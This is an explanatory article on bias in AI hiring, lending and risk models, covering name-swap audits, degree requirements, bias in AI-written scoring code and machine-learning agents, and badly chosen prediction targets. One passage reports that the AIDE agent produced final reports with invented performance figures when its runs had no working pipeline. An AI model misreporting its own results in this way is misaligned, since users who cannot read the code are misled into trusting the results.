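Direct bias by race or gender seems to depend on the model and the task, and newer models do not reliably favour white men. These findings leave open how a model's preferences affect groups whose qualifications differ. Bhargava and colleagues used invented applicants because real applications never match on every qualification, but a neutral rule discriminates through those differences.

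### Why changing the name changes nothing

A counterfactual test changes an applicant's group and keeps their qualifications the same. If a rule passes or rejects applicants based only on their qualifications, this change never affects the result, so the test detects no bias.

The selection rate also depends on how common each set of qualifications is within the group:

selection rate of group a = sum over all x of f(x) × P(x | a)

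Here P(x | a) is the share of group *a* with qualifications *x*. If the qualifications the rule rewards are more common in one group, that group will usually have a higher selection rate, no matter how many names the tester swaps.

A model reading a résumé can see the name, so its decision may depend on both, as f(x, a). The gap between two groups then has two parts:

white rate − Black rate = direct gap + qualification gap

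direct gap = sum over all x of [f(x, white) − f(x, Black)] × P(x | Black)

qualification gap = sum over all x of f(x, white) × [P(x | white) − P(x | Black)]

A name-swap audit estimates the direct gap for the mix of résumés the researchers used, but provides no information about the qualification gap. The finding that newer models have stopped favouring white names therefore concerns only the direct gap. A model with no direct gap could still reject far more Black applicants than white ones.

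Gaebler and colleagues acknowledge a limit of their own name-swap method. A model that deleted names and pronouns before judging applicants would pass the test, but they say passing would provide only "limited assurances", because an applicant's race or gender could still affect the result through other information. When they removed names and pronouns from the real applications, the impact ratios hardly changed, and models could often infer race and gender anyway. The same limit applies to counterfactual tests of scoring code that has no field for race.

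For a more ambitious test, auditors would need to know what education the same applicant would have had if they had grown up in the other group, which editing a résumé can't show.

Researchers can learn more by changing an applicant's qualifications as well as the name. In *Evaluating Bias in LLMs for Job-Resume Matching*, Iso, Pezeshkpour and colleagues (2025) also varied the applicant's college among Ivy League universities, historically Black colleges, women's colleges and little-known colleges. Names had almost no effect in most of the newer models, but the college still mattered. In Llama-3.1, the college had a detectable effect in 40% of occupations, up from 20% in the previous version.

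The effects in that model were at most a few hundredths of a point on a ten-point scale, though, and graduates of historically Black colleges did slightly better on average than Ivy League graduates. The study also varied which college applicants had attended, not whether they had a degree. Chupilkin varied whether applicants had one, so he could detect the preference for degrees. Working out how that preference affects each group also requires knowing how many people in the group have degrees.

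### A degree requirement in numbers

Among Americans over 25, 29.6% of Black people and 38.6% of white people held at least a bachelor's degree in 2024, according to Census Bureau figures in The Journal of Blacks in Higher Education's *Three in Ten Black Americans Over Age 25 Hold a Bachelor’s Degree*. The journal's *The Good News Is That There Are Nearly 9 Million Black Americans* reported in November 2026 that the racial gap persists.

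Suppose 1,000 Black and 1,000 white applicants have degrees at the 2024 rates, and the employer's rule is to interview everyone with a bachelor's degree:

Black selection rate = 296 ÷ 1,000 = 29.6%

white selection rate = 386 ÷ 1,000 = 38.6%

impact ratio = 29.6 ÷ 38.6 = 0.77

The ratio of selection rates is below 0.8, so the requirement fails the four-fifths test. When an auditor swaps the name on every application and runs the rule again, the same 682 applications pass and the same 1,318 fail, so the name-swap gap is zero.

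A paired audit like that of Gao and colleagues would give the same result. In every pair, either both applicants have the degree or neither does, so the rule treats them alike. Gao and colleagues' statistical test uses only pairs whose applicants get different decisions, and here there would be none.

The comparison between Black and white applicants understates the disparity, because Asian Americans have the highest rate. *Educational Attainment by Race and Ethnicity* gives the shares of adults with at least an associate degree, usually a two-year qualification, in 2022. If an employer required one, the impact ratios would be:

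| Group | Associate degree or higher | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Asian | 66.5% | 1.00 |
| White | 52.9% | 0.80 |
| Black | 39.0% | 0.59 |
| American Indian or Alaska Native | 32.2% | 0.48 |
| Hispanic | 29.5% | 0.44 |

A bachelor's requirement produces a smaller disparity by sex. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Census Bureau Releases New Educational Attainment Data* (2025) reports that 40.1% of women and 37.1% of men have a bachelor's degree, so the ratio of men's rate to women's is 0.93. The disparity by age is larger, since 34.2% of people aged 55 and over have the degree, compared with 42.8% of those aged 25 to 39, a ratio of 0.80.

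Like the census figures in *Griggs*, these rates describe the general population, not applicants. Applicants for a management post, whatever their race, are probably more likely to have degrees than the general population, which could bring the ratio closer to 1. An employer with its own application records should use those instead.

A mild preference for degrees may not have the same effect as a requirement. If Chupilkin's hiring results applied to these 2,000 people, the difference in education would lower the average rating of Black applicants by about 0.19 points relative to white applicants (2.13 × 0.09), but the models' direct preference for Black applicants would raise it by 1.14. Black applicants would still be rated roughly 0.95 points higher on average.

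But many employers remove names before screening, so the direct preference has little effect. Suppose the 2,000 applicants are alike except for their degrees, the model can't tell their race, and the employer interviews the 500 with the highest ratings. The 682 graduates would take every place, with an average of 217 going to Black applicants and 283 to white applicants, for a ratio of 0.77 again. Even the slightest preference for degrees works like a requirement when graduates outnumber places and nothing else separates the applicants. With 1,000 places the ratio would rise to 0.87, and in a real pool other differences between applicants would weaken the effect further.

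### Whether the job needs a degree

Name-swap audits are popular partly because they avoid an argument about merit. There is no good reason to treat two résumés differently when only the name differs, but a gap caused by a degree requirement might be justified. For example, a hospital that requires its surgeons to have medical degrees will have a low impact ratio for some groups, and nobody thinks it should drop the requirement.

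The case for a degree is weaker for Chupilkin's operations managers. They already had every essential skill in the job description and three years of strong ratings, so a degree could help only if it predicted something this record doesn't show. Graduates might write better reports or cope better with a later promotion, for example, and a rater who thought so could reasonably add a point or two. The study shows that the models prefer degrees, but it doesn't test whether the preference is justified, because its applicants were fictional and never did the job.

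An employer could settle the question with a validity study that compares graduates and non-graduates who have done the same job and have similar experience and skills. If the graduates didn't perform better, the requirement, like Duke Power's diploma rule, would lack a demonstrated link to job performance. If they did, the employer would still have to consider less discriminatory alternatives, such as a work-sample test or a rule that accepts experience in place of a degree.

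Supervisors who are impressed by degrees may give graduates better reviews for the same work, so late deliveries or staff turnover would be better evidence of an operations manager's performance than a supervisor's opinion. The employer also needs enough non-graduates to compare with graduates. An employer that has always required a degree has none, so an unnecessary requirement can prevent it from collecting evidence against the requirement.

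For loans, the equivalent test is whether graduates repay more reliably than non-graduates with the same income, debts and credit score. A landlord could compare missed rent in the same way. A degree might well predict future earnings, so a lender could have a better argument for using it than a landlord whose applicant has good references from two previous landlords.

### From ratings to written requirements

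Chupilkin measured how models rated individual applicants. He did not ask the models to write a job requirement or a scoring rule, so applying his results to the criteria that models write is an inference.

A model that favours applicants with degrees may also list a degree when someone asks what the job requires. If it did, the written rule could be worse for Black applicants than the model's own ratings, where a preference for Black applicants more than made up for the preference for degrees. A facially neutral rule can't include that offsetting preference because it doesn't mention race, but it can still require a degree.

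However, a model's preference for degrees might not carry over to the job advertisements it helps write. Chupilkin's prompts told the models whether each applicant had a degree, whereas a model drafting a requirement has to bring up degrees itself. Employers in Wiles and Horton's experiment who received AI-written drafts also ended up with vaguer job posts than the others, so a degree requirement in a draft might not appear in the finished advertisement.

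## Scoring code and screening models written by AI

A language model can rate applicants one at a time, as in Chupilkin's experiment, or it can write a program that rates them. An employer needs the model only once to get the program, which is perhaps twenty lines long. The program then scores every applicant, possibly for years, and repeats any mistakes in its code.

Code is easier to check than a model's own ratings, because anyone who can program can read the rule and run it on test data before using it. Researchers have run such checks for several years, but mostly to find out whether the code uses race, sex or another listed attribute directly. Their results are more relevant to disparate treatment than to neutral criteria, though a few bear on both.

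### FairCoder

Du, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *FairCoder*, tested 11 models, from Llama 2 (2023) to GPT-4o (2024). The main test works in three steps:

1. The prompt opens with a neutral example. For hiring, this is a function that scores doctors on medical knowledge, communication skills, compassion and problem solving, with one or two points for each.
2. The prompt then asks for a similar function for another occupation, university subject or medical treatment. It supplies the first line and a description of the person to be scored, which lists ordinary attributes, such as skills, and sensitive ones, such as race, in random order.
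3. The model writes the rest, and a program scans the result for lines that add or subtract points according to a sensitive attribute.

The prompts cover 540 occupations, 320 subjects and 95 treatments, and each model answered every prompt ten times. Human reviewers judged whether each of 200 sampled pieces of code was biased. The scanning program matched their judgments 96% of the time, compared with 68% for GPT-4o.

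Du and colleagues combine two measurements into one score:

refusal rate R = responses that leave out the sensitive attribute ÷ all responses

preference entropy E = −(sum over groups of p × log p) ÷ log(number of groups)

FairScore = R + E − R × E

Here p is the share of the points that goes to each group. E is 1 if every group gets the same number of points and 0 if one group gets all of them. If men get three points for every one that women get, E is 0.81. A model can therefore reach a FairScore of 1 either by never using the attribute or by always treating the groups equally.

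| Model | FairScore | Share of code that works |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 0.93 | 0.68 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.90 | 0.73 |
| GPT-4o | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| Llama2-13B | 0.84 | 0.68 |
| Llama2-7B | 0.83 | 0.65 |
| Llama3-8B | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.82 | 0.95 |
| CodeLlama-7B | 0.78 | 0.73 |
| CodeLlama-13B | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| CodeGemma-7B | 0.63 | 0.66 |

A high FairScore can hide a strong preference. CodeGemma scored 0.93 for age in hiring because it left age out of 93% of its functions. But its preference entropy was 0.01, so when it did use age, it almost always favoured the same group. The high average would not help an employer that happened to get one of those functions.

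The models scored highest on the attributes that researchers have studied most. In hiring, GPT-4o scored 0.99 for gender and 1.00 for race. Its lowest scores were 0.62 for family income in university admissions and 0.65 for patients' income in medical treatment. Most models gave younger job candidates more points than older ones. In admissions, all 11 models gave more points to applicants whose parents had advanced degrees, and most of them favoured applicants from high-income families.

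The admissions results are the most relevant to neutral criteria. Parents' education and income are not protected characteristics under US federal discrimination law, so a line of code that awards points for a parent's PhD mentions no protected group. It would still tend to help white applicants more than Black ones, because Black adults are less likely to hold degrees. Du and colleagues did not run the functions on a population, so the size of that effect is unknown.

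The prompts also made biased code more likely by listing sensitive attributes among the inputs a function could use. Users do much the same when they paste in the column headings of an applicant database, but not when they describe only the job.

### The code bias score

Three researchers at the University of Glasgow ran the generated code on real records instead of scanning it. Chen, Tang and Storer (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Bias in Code Generated by Large Language Models*, mainly tested GPT-4o and repeated part of the work with Gemini, Google's model. Their first task was to sort 1,000 German borrowers into good and bad credit risks using nine attributes, including age, sex, housing and savings. They compared four prompts:

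- The first told the model to use every attribute.
- The second let it choose the attributes it thought essential.
- The third asked what a credit assessment needs before showing the model the list, and then let it choose.
- The fourth explained what protected attributes are, named one, such as sex, and then let the model choose.

Each prompt produced 100 functions. To test a function for sex bias, Chen and colleagues changed the sex in every borrower's record, left everything else alone and counted how many decisions changed. They called the function biased if the share passed 10%. The code bias score is the share of biased functions:

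code bias score = N_b ÷ N

N_b is the number of biased functions and N is the number generated.

Chen and colleagues based the 10% threshold partly on the four-fifths rule. They took the rule's 20% as an upper limit, regarded changes of a few per cent as noise, and chose a figure in between. They acknowledge that no theory supplies a definitive threshold. But the four-fifths rule compares the selection rates of groups, while this test counts people whose own result depends on their sex. A function that refused credit to 9% of women but would have approved them as men would pass, despite openly discriminating.

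When GPT-4o had to use every attribute, its score for sex was 0.62. The score fell to 0.21 when the model could choose which attributes to use, to 0.01 when it first described what a credit assessment needs, and to zero when the prompt named sex as protected. Gemini scored 0.32 for sex when it could choose. Much of the bias in the first result therefore came from the instruction to use every attribute. GPT-4o still used age when it could choose, and its score for age rose from 0.85 to 0.94.

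A score of 0.21 means a lender that asks once has about a one-in-five chance of getting a function that fails the test. Two lenders could send the same prompt and get different rules, and each would apply its own rule to every borrower.

Chen and colleagues also had GPT-4o write functions that predict whether someone earns more than $50,000 and whether a defendant will reoffend. The table gives the code bias scores. The second prompt is the baseline, and the last two columns show the two most effective of four further attempts to reduce bias.

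| Task and attribute | Model chooses | Model first says what it needs | Prompt names the attribute as protected | Worked examples with reasoning | Second model audits the code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit: sex | 0.21 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Income: age | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.00 | 0.06 | 0.47 |
| Income: sex | 0.78 | 0.36 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.04 |
| Income: race | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
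| Income: marital status | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.06 |
| Reoffending: age | 0.82 | 0.86 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.04 |
| Reoffending: sex | 0.74 | 0.58 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Reoffending: race | 0.07 | 0.80 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The baseline scores for income are weak evidence about hiring or lending, even though they look alarming. Age and sex are correlated with income, and the prompt asked for a prediction, not a decision about who deserves something. The jump from 0.07 to 0.80 in the score for race and reoffending is harder to dismiss, and it came from a prompt that sounds as if it should have helped.

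Two other measures helped less. Showing the model three sample functions without reasoning lowered the score for sex in the income task from 0.78 to 0.41. Asking it to reason first about which attributes the task needs lowered that score to 0.05, but left the score for age in the reoffending task at 0.82.

The zeros in the table are somewhat suspect because the prompt named the attribute that the test then changed. The worked examples came from functions that had already passed the test for that attribute, and the auditing model received the percentage of changed decisions after each revision. These methods show that GPT-4o will stop using an attribute once somebody points it out, but not what it uses instead. The income data, for example, include a "relationship" attribute with the values "husband" and "wife". A function could ignore sex, give points to husbands and still pass, since the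 test changes the person's sex but leaves "husband" as it was.

### Reasoning before coding

Many newer models write out their reasoning before they answer. *How Reasoning Shapes Social Bias in LLM-Generated Code?* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reran the FairCoder tasks with and without this step on nine open models, the newest from the Qwen3 family released in 2025. The older models were prompted to reason with "Let's think step-by-step!", while the Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1 models did so by default. Its bias rate is the share of functions that give different groups different numbers of points.

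| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Llama2-13B | 0.80 | 0.18 |
| CodeLlama-7B | 0.78 | 0.21 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.56 | 0.07 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-7B | 0.56 | 0.36 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.63 | 0.51 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.71 | 0.59 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 0.65 | 0.58 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.47 | 0.46 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| Average | 0.64 | 0.40 |

The average improvement depends heavily on the first three models. Without them, the bias rate falls only from 0.60 to 0.52. The code from those three also got much worse. On an automatic check for errors and poor style, scored from 0 to 1, Llama2-13B fell from 0.80 to 0.27, CodeLlama from 0.47 to 0.14 and Qwen3-32B from 0.83 to 0.47. Some of their functions may have looked fairer only because they no longer contained a proper scoring rule.

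Reasoning also did little to make biased functions less lopsided, with preference entropy rising only from 0.81 to 0.83. In one case the reasoning included a warning against unfairly disadvantaging certain groups, but the code that followed gave a point to any applicant who was male or from a minority.

Rabbi, Ling and colleagues (2026) found in *Social Bias in LLM-Generated Code* that prompting models to think step by step and consider fairness could make their code more biased. They tested four models from 2024 or earlier on 343 tasks, such as deciding who qualifies for a benefit or a licence. With this prompt, the share of biased functions rose from 61% to 73% for GPT-3.5 and from 40% to 56% for Google's codechat-bison. It hardly changed for Claude 3 Haiku and fell slightly for CodeLlama-70B.

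The two studies used different models and tasks, so they don't strictly contradict each other. Reasoning seems to help most when the prompt directs the model to identify which attributes the decision needs. Rabbi and colleagues got their best result by having a separate agent list the required attributes and ban all others before any code was written. With a second agent checking the code afterwards, bias was 65% lower than with GPT-3.5 alone.

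Sun and colleagues built a system that detects biased reasoning, has another model rewrite it, and then generates the code. On the FairCoder tasks, it cut the average bias rate of five models from 0.56 to 0.09. On 32 unfamiliar tasks, tested with one model, the rate fell only from 60% to 54%, which suggests that much of the gain depended on prior knowledge of the benchmark.

### Rules that name no group

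The following function is an invented example of what a model might write for an employer:

```python
def evaluate_accountant(candidate):
    score = 0
    if candidate.exam_score >= 80:
        score += 2
    if candidate.gender == "male":
        score += 1
    if candidate.employment_gap_months > 6:
        score -= 2
    return score
```

The tests described so far could all catch the line about gender, but they would normally miss the line about employment gaps because it mentions none of the attributes they check.

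Suppose the employer deletes the gender line and interviews everyone who scores at least 2. If all applicants do well in the exam, but 30% of the women and 10% of the men have a gap of more than six months, then 70% of the women and 90% of the men get an interview. The impact ratio is 0.78, which fails the four-fifths test. But the corrected function would have a perfect FairScore for gender and could never add to the code bias score for sex.

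Sun and colleagues acknowledge this limit and call their bias rate a conservative estimate because it can miss proxies. *Now You See Me Now You Don't* (2026), a paper on detecting proxies in areas such as lending, distinguishes simple proxies, which are single features linked to a protected characteristic, from complex proxies, which are sets of features jointly linked to one. A scanner could look for postcodes or surnames, but it would have much more trouble detecting three harmless-looking conditions that exclude one group only in combination.

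The best available hint of how often models add neutral criteria comes from the benchmark used by Rabbi and colleagues, which counts education and employment status as sensitive attributes, alongside race, gender and religion. Depending on the model, 12% to 35% of functions treated people differently based on education, and 10% to 33% based on employment status. A rule based on either can be facially neutral. But the benchmark listed these attributes in the prompt, as FairCoder did, and nobody calculated how the resulting rules would affect racial groups or disabled people.

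### Agents that build whole models

Many screening systems use a statistical model trained on past cases instead of a handwritten scoring function. A language model can also write the code for this. The code, called a machine-learning pipeline, prepares the data, selects the features, trains the statistical model and tests it.

*From If-Statements to ML Pipelines* (Bui, Heilmann and colleagues, 2026) compares machine-learning pipelines with simple if-then rules, both written by AI, on seven tasks, including credit scoring and employee assessment. It covers ten models, the newest being GPT-5 Mini (2025). Sensitive attributes appeared in about 88% of pipelines and 59% of if-then rules. The models could filter out irrelevant features. Llama 3.3, for example, kept 89% of sensitive attributes but only 11% of deliberately irrelevant ones, such as favourite colour.

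A longer list of features made little difference to the pipelines. With five non-sensitive attributes available for predicting crime rates, Llama 3.3 used sensitive ones in 90% of its if-then rules and 95% of its pipelines. With 90 available, it used sensitive ones in 20% of rules and 93% of pipelines. Rules and pipelines may differ because a short rule has room for only a few conditions, while a pipeline can include every attribute and rely on training to determine how much each one matters. General instructions to avoid bias didn't help with either kind of code.

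Bui and colleagues point out that a pipeline that uses race may or may not produce unequal results, depending on the data. Removing race doesn't guarantee equal results either. To find out, somebody has to train the model and compare its performance across groups.

In *Be Fair! Can Machine Learning Engineering Agents Adhere to Fairness Constraints?* (June 2026), Richter, Stoyanovich and Schelter did this with two agents, AIDE and Amazon's MLZero. Such agents take raw data and a task description, then write, run and revise pipelines until one predicts well. AIDE used OpenAI's GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1-mini and o4-mini, and MLZero used GPT-4.1. All three models were released in 2025.

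The task was to tell malignant skin lesions from benign ones. The agents trained on more than 17,000 images labelled by skin tone, and Richter and colleagues tested the results on 656 other images, balanced between light and dark skin. The prediction target was set in advance, so the study does not examine the harm that a badly chosen target can do.

Each agent received one of four instructions, written as if by a dermatologist. The first only described the task. The second added "Be fair towards skin tone." The third asked for the smallest possible gap in accuracy between light and dark skin without worse performance overall, and the fourth also suggested techniques, such as giving some groups' images more weight in training. Each agent ran seven times with each instruction, for 56 runs in all.

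Richter and colleagues measured accuracy with AUC, the chance that a system assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen malignant image than to a randomly chosen benign one. A perfect system scores 1 and random guessing scores 0.5. They measured fairness as the difference between the highest and lowest AUC among skin-tone groups. For comparison, they used three dermatologists' judgments and three expert-written pipelines.

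The experts did better than the agents on both accuracy and fairness. Every agent-built pipeline had an AUC at least ten percentage points below the dermatologists', and results varied widely between runs. The expert pipeline trained on images without duplicates was much fairer than anything the agents built. AIDE did better than MLZero on both measures and used about 6 million tokens (the units of text a model processes), compared with MLZero's 86 million.

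Asking for fairness changed the code more than it changed the results:

- With the first two instructions, AIDE's pipelines never used the skin-tone labels and never measured fairness, even when the instruction asked for it.
- With the third, three of AIDE's seven pipelines correctly measured the gap and tried to reduce it.
- With the fourth, all seven did, often by giving images from less common skin tones more weight.
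- MLZero sometimes used skin tone as an ordinary feature for prediction. Even with the fourth instruction, only two of its seven pipelines gave more weight to particular skin tones.

None of this reliably reduced the gap. The pipelines that reweighted the images often performed close to chance on the darkest skin. Reweighting makes the existing images of dark skin count for more, but it can't supply information that the system has failed to learn from them.

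AIDE's first pipelines did not use skin tone, so they would have passed any test for direct use of a protected characteristic. They still worked less well for some groups than for others. Disparate impact law addresses this kind of harm, although here the disparity is in accuracy rather than selection rates.

The study is small and exploratory, with one medical task and seven runs per condition. The expert pipelines also had an advantage, since the final version of each model was chosen by weighing overall accuracy against the gap between groups. The agents' search optimized for predictive performance, and a sentence about fairness in the instructions may not change that objective. In *Exploring the impact of fairness-aware criteria in AutoML*, Simões and Correia (2026) added fairness measures to the objective of a conventional automated search for pipelines. Average fairness improved by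 14.5%, while predictive power fell by 9.4%.

Richter and colleagues also found that, because of a bug in AIDE, some runs finished without a working pipeline, yet the agent still wrote a final report with invented performance figures. A dermatologist who couldn't read the code would have had no reason to doubt those figures.

### The age of the models tested

None of these studies of bias in code tested a model released in 2026. Audits of résumé screening are more up to date, since Gao and colleagues included GPT-5.4-mini and other models released as late as April 2026. In *FML-bench*, Zou, Lam and colleagues (2026) ran AIDE and five other agents with GPT-5.4 on 18 research tasks in ten areas, one of which was fairness. Their headline scores average over all ten areas, so they are weak evidence about fairness.

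Current models write much better code and may well make fewer of the mistakes that spoiled the skin-lesion pipelines, but they don't necessarily choose fairer criteria. When Bui and colleagues compared Qwen2.5 models of different sizes, the smallest used sensitive attributes most often, and a mid-sized model, rather than the largest, used them least.

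## Choosing what a risk model predicts

Richter and colleagues decided in advance what the skin-lesion classifiers built by their agents would predict. Most organisations start with a vaguer goal, such as finding the patients who most need help, and somebody has to pick a database column to represent it. A badly chosen column can disadvantage a protected group even if the model never uses race and predicts that column very accurately.

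### Healthcare cost and health need

The best-known example is an algorithm that US hospitals and insurers used to choose patients for "high-risk care management" programmes, which give people with complex illnesses extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues compared the algorithm's scores with the health records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at one academic hospital. The study shows how much harm a prediction target can do, but because human developers built the algorithm, it doesn't show which targets language models choose.

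The algorithm used a year of insurance claims, including age, sex, diagnoses, medications and past costs, to predict how much each patient's care would cost the following year. It did not use race. The hospital automatically flagged patients who scored in the top 3% and asked doctors to consider anyone above the 55th percentile.

Cost is a tempting target because insurers already record it and care for sicker people usually costs more. It was also the industry's usual choice. When the Society of Actuaries evaluated ten widely used algorithms, it measured their accuracy by how well they predicted cost.

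Measured by cost, the algorithm treated Black and white patients almost equally. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and white patients $4,995. But at the score that triggered automatic flagging, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average and white patients had 3.8. Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia than white patients with the same score.

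The health system spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, the difference was $1,801 a year. Everyone in the study had insurance, but Obermeyer and colleagues point to other barriers to care, such as transport, work, child care, distrust of doctors and doctors' prejudices. Black patients had fewer operations and specialist visits, and more emergency visits and dialysis. A Black patient therefore had to be sicker than a white patient to reach the same cost and the same score, and a more accurate prediction of cost would not have helped.

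The usual checks would have missed this. Changing the race in a patient's record would not have changed the score, and comparing predicted with actual costs would have shown little difference between the groups. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (2026) points out more generally that fairness evaluations do not directly address whether an algorithm predicts what it is supposed to.

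Even the impact ratio is misleading here. Black patients accounted for 11.9% of the yearly records in the sample and 17.7% of those the algorithm flagged, so it flagged them about 1.6 times as often as white patients. Under the four-fifths rule, white patients would look like the disadvantaged group, with a ratio of 0.63. But Black patients were much sicker on average, with 1.9 chronic conditions compared with 1.2 for white patients, so they should have made up an even larger share of those flagged. When groups differ in need, an auditor has to compare people who are equally sick.

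### Changing the target

Obermeyer and colleagues estimated the size of the harm with a simulation. They replaced a white patient just above the threshold with a sicker Black patient just below it, and repeated this until the Black and white patients at the threshold were equally sick. The Black share of flagged patients rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

No hospital could use that procedure in practice, because it chooses whom to swap by race and relies on illnesses recorded in the year that the score was supposed to predict. A second experiment gives a better idea of what a hospital could achieve by changing the target. The researchers used the same hospital's data, excluding race, to train three new models, each to predict a different outcome. The table describes the 3% of patients whom each model ranked highest.

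| Prediction target | Black share of patients | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Predicting illness instead of total cost nearly doubled the Black share. The patients it selected also accounted for more of the illness and less of the spending, so a hospital that only wanted to identify expensive patients would have a reason to keep predicting total cost. That reason is weaker than it looks, because care management mostly works by preventing emergencies and increases spending on primary care. In US discrimination law, either of the other targets would be a serious candidate for a "less discriminatory alternative".

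Hospitals may not need much data to compare targets like these. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* describes a method for identifying the least biased of the three. Its developers tested the method on a sample of 1,024 patients, with equal numbers of Black and white people.

The manufacturer repeated the main analysis on 3.7 million insured patients and confirmed the result. Black patients in its data had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. When Obermeyer's team and the company replaced future cost with an index that combined predicted health and predicted cost, the excess fell 84%, to 7,758.

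Optum, the company behind the algorithm, called the researchers' conclusion "misleading", according to a news report in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm from AI. It argued that hospitals also relied on other information, especially the doctor's expertise. The hospital's records give this defence little support. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. The share would have been 18.3% if doctors had picked at random among patients with similar scores, and 26.9% if they had picked those with the worst predicted health.

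Doctors may have corrected so little because each saw only a few of the algorithm's decisions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, notes that clinicians see alerts one patient at a time and can't judge from them how well a model works across a population. New York regulators told Optum to stop using the algorithm or produce evidence against the study, according to another report in the AI Incident Database.

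### When past help changes the records

Cost was a poor measure of need. A recorded outcome can mislead even when it measures the right thing, because earlier decisions may have changed it. *Ground(less) Truth* (Guerdan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) treats these as separate faults, and a target can have both. Its examples of imperfect measures include supervisors' reviews as a measure of job performance and re-arrest as a measure of reoffending.

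The second fault is called decision dependency. Suppose a child-protection agency wants to know which children will be in danger if it does nothing. Its records show what happened to each child, but social workers helped some of the families. If the help worked, those families look in the records as though they never needed it.

Researchers describe the difference with four symbols. X stands for what the agency knows about a person, and T is 1 if the person received help and 0 if not. Y is the recorded outcome, and Y(0) is the outcome the person would have had without help. The agency wants the average of Y(0) for people with features X, but a model trained on all the records estimates the average of Y:

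what the agency needs = E[Y(0) | X]

what the records give = E[Y | X]

When help reduces risk, the records understate the risk that people would face without it:

E[Y | X] = E[Y(0) | X] − (share helped × average reduction in risk among those helped)

An invented example shows how this could affect two groups unequally. Everyone in both groups faces a 40% risk without help, and help halves it to 20%. In the past, caseworkers helped half of group A and a tenth of group B:

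recorded risk in group A = 0.5 × 40% + 0.5 × 20% = 30%

recorded risk in group B = 0.9 × 40% + 0.1 × 20% = 38%

A model trained on these records would rank group B as riskier, even though the groups have the same need. It would not need group membership as an input, since a proxy such as postcode could be enough. If the agency then helped everyone with a predicted risk above 35%, it would help all of group B and nobody in group A. In the following year's records, the risk would be 40% in group A and 20% in group B, so a model retrained on them would reverse the ranking. Real groups contain people with different levels of risk, so the effect would seldom be this extreme.

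In this example, the group that received more help in the past loses out, whereas in the healthcare case it was the group that had received less care. Decision dependency could therefore harm or benefit a disadvantaged group, depending on whom an agency helped in the past and how well the help worked.

*Counterfactual Risk Assessments, Evaluation, and Fairness* (Coston, Mishler and colleagues, 2019) found that a standard fairness correction can increase a model's errors and make them unequal between groups. The researchers simulated 100,000 people in two groups with equal risk, and treated 71% of one group and 40% of the other. A model that estimated risk without treatment performed equally well for both groups. The researchers then adjusted its scores to equalise the error rates, but measured the errors against the recorded outcomes, as developers normally do. The extent to which the scores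 missed real risk, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.50 in both groups to 0.58 in the group treated more and 0.64 in the group treated less.

One study examined more than 30,000 calls to a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Hotline workers decide whether to "screen in" a call, which opens an investigation and can lead to services for the family. A model trained on all the records was set to screen in half of the calls, as the county did. It would have screened out nearly half of the cases in which the county later removed the child from home. A model trained only on calls that workers had screened out would have missed 27% of those cases.

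This is strong evidence that decision dependency can ruin a risk model, but weaker evidence that it produces racial disparities. Workers were more likely to investigate Black families, yet recorded outcomes were balanced by race, and the model trained on all the records understated the risk for both Black and white families. It is also unclear which error harms a family more, since being screened out can mean losing services but also means avoiding an investigation.

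### Eleven models and seven prompts

Analysts can now ask a language model to build a risk model, and the code it writes determines whether the risk model accounts for help people received in the past. *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (Zhang and Coston, 2026) tested this on 11 models from OpenAI and Anthropic. The study ran six in August 2026, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8, and five newer ones in September: OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, and Anthropic's Sonnet 5.5, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1.

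The tasks came from three settings:

- In child welfare, the right target was the risk that somebody would report a child again within six months if workers did not investigate. Zhang and Coston invented the records, basing them on the Allegheny County data.
- In healthcare, it was a patient's expected cost without care management. The records were an altered version of synthetic data that Obermeyer and colleagues had released.
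- In employment, it was a jobseeker's expected earnings without a training programme, using altered data from a well-known American study of job training.

Each prompt described the task, explained the columns, showed ten rows of data and asked for Python code. The child-welfare prompt, for example, asked for a model of the column "re_referred" to inform future screening decisions. Each prompt had seven versions. The first gave no further guidance, and the others gave help ranging from a plain description of the setting to exact instructions. Zhang and Coston used four datasets, two of which were versions of the child-welfare data. Each model answered every prompt 30 times for each dataset, which produced 9,240 responses.

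The simplest correct solution is to train only on people who received no help. If help did not depend on anything relevant that the records leave out, those people show what would have happened to similar people who did receive it:

E[Y(0) | X] = E[Y | X, T = 0]

Zhang and Coston also accepted two other solutions. A model could train on everybody, with help as one of the inputs, and then assume no help when making predictions. Or it could give more weight to unhelped people who resemble those who usually get help. Claude Opus 4.8 judged whether the code, which nobody ran, did any of these things. On the main sample of responses from newer models, its judgments matched a human reviewer's in 104 of 105 cases.

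The table gives the share of responses with suitable code. Its child-welfare figures are for the simpler of the two datasets.

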